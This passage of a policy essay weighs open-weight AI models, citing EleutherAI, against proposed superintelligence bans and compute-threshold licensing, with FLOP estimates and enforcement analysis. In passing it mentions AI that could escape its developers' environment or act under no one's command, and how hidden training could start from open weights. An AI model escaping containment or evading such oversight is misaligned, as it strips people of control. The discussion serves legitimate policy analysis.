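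| Stella Biderman | AI safety is "a real and pressing issue" (2023) | Closed models are not safe, and governments should support open development (2023) |

Black and Leahy provide the clearest evidence that views on AI risk and views on open models can change separately. In February 2022 they published a model and warned of catastrophe in the accompanying paper. By April they had a company whose default was not to publish, though they had not become noticeably more or less worried about AI. They thought different projects needed different rules. The evidence from Huebner and Belrose is less direct. Both worked for an open institute, but neither has a known statement on open weights, and an interpretability researcher may care more about having good colleagues than about her employer's publication policy.

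Seven people can show that a combination of views is possible, but not how common it is. They are also an unusual group. Suppose that half of 400 AI researchers fear catastrophe, half favour open models, and the two views are unrelated, so that 100 people hold each combination of views. The 100 who neither fear catastrophe nor favour openness have no reason to join a group like EleutherAI. If everyone else joins, all the members who don't fear catastrophe favour openness, compared with half of those who do. Fear and openness would then seem opposed within the group, although they are unrelated among the 400 researchers.

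EleutherAI probably also put off people who feared catastrophe and thought that releasing models would bring it closer. If all of them had stayed away, everyone in the group would have favoured openness, however much they feared AI. People also joined the real server out of boredom or resentment at not having access to GPT-3, so neither calculation describes it. But both show why EleutherAI's alumni are a poor sample for estimating how fear of AI affects views on open models elsewhere.

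## What a ban on superintelligence would mean for open models

A government could ban superintelligence and still let EleutherAI publish every model it has made, because each took far less computing power to train than the level at which ControlAI wants licensing to begin. A ban would conflict with the open release of models near the frontier. It would also conflict with publishing research that reduces the computing power needed for training, since that research would gradually undermine any limit on computing power.

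### Where the limits would be

Many plans for controlling advanced AI use a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a rule applies. Regulators count this computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. *Beyond the Threshold*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, favours such limits because a developer either exceeded them or didn't, while people can argue endlessly about a test of ability.

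ControlAI gave its figures in *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a policy brief meant for any country. It proposed three licences:

- **A training licence** for anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Applicants would have to explain how they would reduce the risks, and how they would shut down a system that posed unacceptable ones.
- **A compute licence** for data centres and cloud providers that can do more than 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. They would have to track their hardware and know who their customers were.
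- **An application licence** for anyone who builds on a licensed model. Approval would be automatic if the changes didn't make the model significantly more capable.

The EU's AI Act also uses a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, but developers who exceed it take on extra duties and don't need a licence. MIRI proposed a much stricter policy that would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor any training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. The online essay Keep the Future Human gives 10²⁷ FLOP as an example of a looser limit.

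The British and American bills define superintelligence by what it can do rather than by an amount of compute. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, gives no compute figure for the bill's temporary pause either.

### GPT-NeoX-20B and a leading open model of 2026

The usual estimate of training computation is 6 × *N* × *D*, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens the model processes in training. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

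GPT-NeoX-20B has about 20 billion parameters, and the usual figure for its training text is 472 billion tokens:

6 × (20 × 10⁹) × (472 × 10⁹) ≈ 5.7 × 10²² FLOP

The hardware allows a rough check of this estimate. EleutherAI used 96 Nvidia A100 processors for 1,830 hours, and each can do at most about 312 trillion of these operations a second, so together they could have done at most about 2 × 10²³. Processors rarely reach their top speed in training, so the estimate is plausible. Even the upper limit is a fiftieth of ControlAI's threshold.

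For comparison, the research organisation Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a hundred times as much as GPT-NeoX-20B. Moonshot released a stronger successor in April, but Epoch AI gives no compute estimate for it.

| Rule | GPT-NeoX-20B | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI: monitoring from 10²² FLOP | 5.7 times the threshold | 580 times the threshold |
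| MIRI: ban above 10²⁴ FLOP | About 1/18 of the limit | 5.8 times the limit |
| ControlAI: licence above 10²⁵ FLOP | About 1/180 of the threshold | 58% of the threshold |
| EU: extra duties above 10²⁵ FLOP | About 1/180 of the threshold | 58% of the threshold |
| Keep the Future Human: example limit of 10²⁷ FLOP | About 1/18,000 of the limit | About 1/170 of the limit |

The tenfold difference between the two thresholds matters a great deal for open models. Epoch AI estimates that training four others from 2025, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and the Chinese models GLM-4.7, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-235B, took between 4.2 and 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP each. MIRI's limit would have prohibited all four, while none would have needed a licence under ControlAI's proposal. Under MIRI's rules, EleutherAI could still have trained GPT-NeoX-20B and the models for its study of data filtering, but only with monitoring.

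ControlAI's compute licence would have affected EleutherAI through its cloud provider, CoreWeave. The 96 processors EleutherAI used could do at most about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, a third of the level that requires a licence, but CoreWeave owned them and would probably have needed a licence for its business as a whole. It would then have had to identify its customer, which in 2021 was a Discord server with no formal membership, where some people were known only by their usernames.

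### Why computing power is a poor measure of danger

Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so training it again would require a licence under ControlAI's rules. Training Kimi K2.5 took about a quarter as much compute and wouldn't require one. Yet Kimi K2.5 scores 148 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models, while the first version of GPT-4 scores 126. The rules would therefore require a licence only for the weaker model, which makes little sense as a safety measure.

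*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) warned of this problem. Compute is an imperfect proxy for risk, and better algorithms let models reach the same ability with less of it, so a fixed threshold gradually misses models it was meant to cover.

A model's design also affects the count. Qwen3-235B has 235 billion parameters but uses only 22 billion of them for each token, and the formula includes only those. If it had used all of them, training on the same text would have taken about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well above ControlAI's threshold.

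ControlAI proposes prohibiting certain abilities regardless of how much computation a model uses. Its regulator could act against a model below the computation threshold if the model surpassed human intelligence in general tasks, could escape the environment its developers put it in, or improved other AI systems. The proposal would also forbid "unbounded" AI, meaning any system whose developers can't give a robust argument that it won't use dangerous abilities.

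Such an argument is easy to make for a small research model like Pythia, because it has no dangerous abilities. It is much harder to make for a strong open model, since the developer would have to show that the model stayed safe after strangers had retrained it. The rule against AI improving AI could also prohibit harmless research if a regulator read it literally. For example, EleutherAI's researchers used one language model to list technical terms for filtering another's training data.

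### Licensing something anyone can copy

ControlAI doesn't mention open weights in its brief, but two of its licences depend on someone staying in control of the model. A developer can't carry out a shutdown plan on copies that other people have downloaded. A regulator can't require an application licence for a modified model if it never learns of the modification. EleutherAI says that people have downloaded its models over 100 million times. Even if most of those downloads were repeats, no regulator could have tracked what everyone did with the models.

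ControlAI's system would probably effectively ban publishing the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, unless the regulator made an exception. That would go much further than its stated purpose of preventing superintelligence, because several closed models had already crossed this threshold by 2025 and nobody claims that they were superintelligent.

The American bill could restrict open models more directly. Its definition of superintelligence includes any system that "can easily be modified" to match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks. Mainly the developer's staff can modify a closed model, but anyone can try to modify an open one, so a court might have to consider what programmers anywhere in the world could easily do with it. Matching human performance is also a low bar for something called superintelligence, and some prosecutors might think existing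 models already meet it.

The bill's new AI department could supervise the destruction of a superintelligent system inside a company's data centre, but not on every computer that holds a copy.

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a middle course, in which a developer could publish a more capable model only after demonstrating that publishing it was safe in context. This is compatible with both EleutherAI's proposal for heavier duties above a threshold and a ban on superintelligence. But someone has to decide what counts as a demonstration. ControlAI wants a board that could set the thresholds itself. In the letter on California's SB 1047, EleutherAI had objected to much the same power. This is probably the clearest conflict between the two organisations' proposals.

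### How far open models trail closed ones

Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January (Epoch AI, *Open-weight models*). The difference was 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, about the same as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The open-closed gap had widened slightly since October 2025, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

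The true gap may be larger. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* compared public tests with private ones, whose questions developers can't train on, and concluded that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that correction also applied to Epoch AI's figure, the lag would be closer to eight months. The post adds that private tests may overstate the gap, because testers often run open models through outside companies that may serve them badly.

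A lag of this size matters to a ban because laws take longer than that to pass. Suppose a company trains a closed model in January that turns out to be capable of most of the work of building superintelligence. A government can order the company to stop using it. But if open developers reach the same level in May and publish their weights, an order in June can't take that ability out of circulation. The ban therefore has to be in force before the first such model exists, which is one reason ControlAI emphasizes precursors.

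A ban would also let open models eventually catch up with closed ones if governments stopped the leading companies at a fixed level and allowed open developers to continue up to it. Leahy's 2022 limit on EleutherAI's releases would still allow them to catch up. Astral Codex Ten based its relaxed view of open models partly on closed models' head start, which would then disappear, though open models would also stop getting more dangerous.

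Someone who secretly broke the ban could then start from the best published weights. If a forbidden system took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train and an open model provided the first 10²⁵, the secret project would have to hide only the other half. On a cluster just below ControlAI's licensing level, this would take more than three years even at full speed, which is short compared with the 20 years the ban is meant to last.

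It is less certain that open developers could keep up their progress without leading companies to follow. Kimi K2.5 scores only 2 points below GPT-5, which came out less than six months earlier and, by Epoch AI's speculative estimate, took about 11 times as much computation. Part of this saving in computation may come from distilling the leading companies' models. If those companies stopped building stronger models, open developers would have no new ones to distil.

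### What each side has said about the other's proposals

Leahy now openly criticizes the release of strong AI. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, a 2026 essay for ControlAI, he and Alfour list "releasing open-source software" first among the ways AI companies have harmed American national security. They also list publishing key techniques in research papers. They write that nobody would let Lockheed Martin publish critical details of the F-35 fighter, "much less make the actual weapon systems freely available to the public".

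Leahy and Alfour make the comparison about large American companies' most advanced systems, and they don't mention EleutherAI. It would be unfair to EleutherAI's models, which are useful for research but not as weapons. After he stopped running EleutherAI, Leahy wrote in a comment that he strongly expected it to keep withholding anything that would advance the state of the art.

Leahy and Alfour also object to public access to closed models. They say the companies protect these models with "only superficial guardrails" and shouldn't give adversaries access to them at all. Biderman had made much the same complaint about the guardrails to senators in 2023, but she concluded that outsiders should be able to examine the models.

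Leahy and Alfour oppose a ban on new American data centres because they regard it as unilateral disarmament. They want agreements that take effect only when enough countries have joined. This reasoning doesn't rule out a national ban on publishing model weights, since a country that stops publishing its models can still build and use them. But most of the strongest open models are Chinese, and an American ban on publication would leave those available to everyone.

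EleutherAI has no known position on a pause or on banning superintelligence. Biderman mentions neither in her statement to the senators, and she and Leahy are not known to have discussed a ban with each other in public. The strongest criticism of a pause by someone at EleutherAI is Belrose's 2023 essay, which she wrote as an individual.

### Whether it matters who has the technology

Sanders said when he announced his bill in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* that humanity's future "cannot be left in the hands of a handful of Big Tech oligarchs". EleutherAI makes almost the same complaint, but Sanders wants to stop the companies from building the most powerful systems, while EleutherAI wants more people to be able to study and build AI.

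Their remedies differ partly because they are thinking of different systems. It matters a great deal who uses an AI that does what its user wants, but hardly matters who switches on one that nobody can control. Pinsent Masons reported that Sobel told the British Parliament a superintelligence would be a rogue power "under no one's command". If so, giving everyone a copy wouldn't distribute power, because the owners couldn't control their copies.

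EleutherAI's best reply is that this covers only superintelligence. A ban would leave the strongest permitted models with the companies that already have them, perhaps for decades, and those models could still give their owners great power over everyone else. The Future of Life Institute also proposed that ending the ban should require a broad scientific consensus. If it did, outside researchers would be needed, because a consensus among the companies' own employees would convince few people.

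ControlAI can accept most of this. Scientists could keep studying open models below the limit, and ControlAI's proposals don't require the companies to keep their existing systems private. ControlAI would still say that no amount of access to weaker models makes it safe to build an uncontrollable one. The two sides disagree about how early a model becomes dangerous enough that its developer has to keep the weights private, though I think they have no deep disagreement about a model like Pythia.

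### Whether open research speeds up the frontier

Biderman told senators that open researchers had always been the "core innovation engine" of AI. She credited them with the algorithms behind ChatGPT and important ways of training models more efficiently. A supporter of a ban could quote this against her, because if open research drives progress, it also brings superintelligence closer.

Defenders of open research can reply, as the 2022 paper on GPT-NeoX-20B did, that publication mainly helps people who are behind. That is harder to argue about a new training method, because the leading companies can adopt it immediately and run it on far more hardware than anyone else.

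Leahy and Alfour use the falling cost of training GPT-2 to show how much algorithms matter. They say training an equivalent model now costs about $73, and call this a more than five-hundredfold improvement in training efficiency. But part of the drop in cost must come from cheaper hardware, which lowers the price of each operation, not the number of operations needed.

Even slower improvement would be a serious problem for a 20-year ban. If researchers halve the computation needed for a given ability every year, then after 20 years they need about a millionth as much, so what takes 10²⁵ FLOP today would take about 10¹⁹. Training GPT-NeoX-20B took roughly 6,000 times that much. One commenter on MIRI's thresholds thought that 10²⁰ FLOP, or 27 hours on a single modern AI processor, might already be enough for superintelligence if someone knew how to build it, but considered a limit that low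 very impractical to enforce.

Governments would therefore have to keep lowering the threshold until it covered ordinary university research, or restrict the research that makes training cheaper. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by MIRI's team, would prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect. EleutherAI studies how models learn and publishes its training software, so such a rule might cover some of its work even if its models never reached the threshold.

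EleutherAI could answer that the same research helps people understand and control AI, and that governments can notice a published discovery more easily than a secret one. Conjecture took the opposite view in its infohazard policy, which treated faster training methods as the clearest case for secrecy. The better answer depends on whether a ban is in force. While companies are racing, a small group gains little time by withholding a method. Under an effective ban, fewer people would be looking for such methods, and publishing one would do more to weaken the limit.

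### Whether governments can enforce a ban without taking too much power

Miotti argued in Persuasion that governments can enforce a ban because advanced AI depends on a few suppliers. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, Nvidia designs most of them, and the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print them. Large data centres are also visible from space. The Federation of American Scientists used free satellite images to follow the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates.

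These controls apply to hardware, so governments could let people share models and still watch for large training projects. This approach is the most promising way to combine a ban with openness. Miotti admits that it may not last, because better algorithms and smaller chips could make the necessary resources too small to monitor within a few years. Governments would then have to inspect what people do on ordinary computers, which would be far more intrusive.

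Belrose feared that the institutions needed for a worldwide pause could lead to permanent tyranny. ControlAI's proposals give some support to this worry. The national regulators it proposes could order shutdowns, delete AI systems and bring criminal cases. In an essay, Leahy and Alfour also suggest sanctions on countries that automate too much of their economy, and write that countries have a right to self-defence against any country that pursues superintelligence. They don't explain there who would decide that a country was doing so.

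ControlAI's best reply is that the ban would bind governments as well as companies, and that countries would check each other, so no single government would control the system. The alternative also concentrates power, because the companies that win the race would have the strongest AI and no agreement restraining them. This is a persuasive argument against letting the race continue, but it doesn't solve the problem within each country, where a regulator that licenses companies may find it easier to work with large firms than with volunteers.

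Biderman wants outsiders to be able to check training data, tests and results. Inspectors enforcing a treaty against superintelligence would need much the same records to show that nobody was violating it. Governments could publish most of these records without publishing the weights of the most powerful models.
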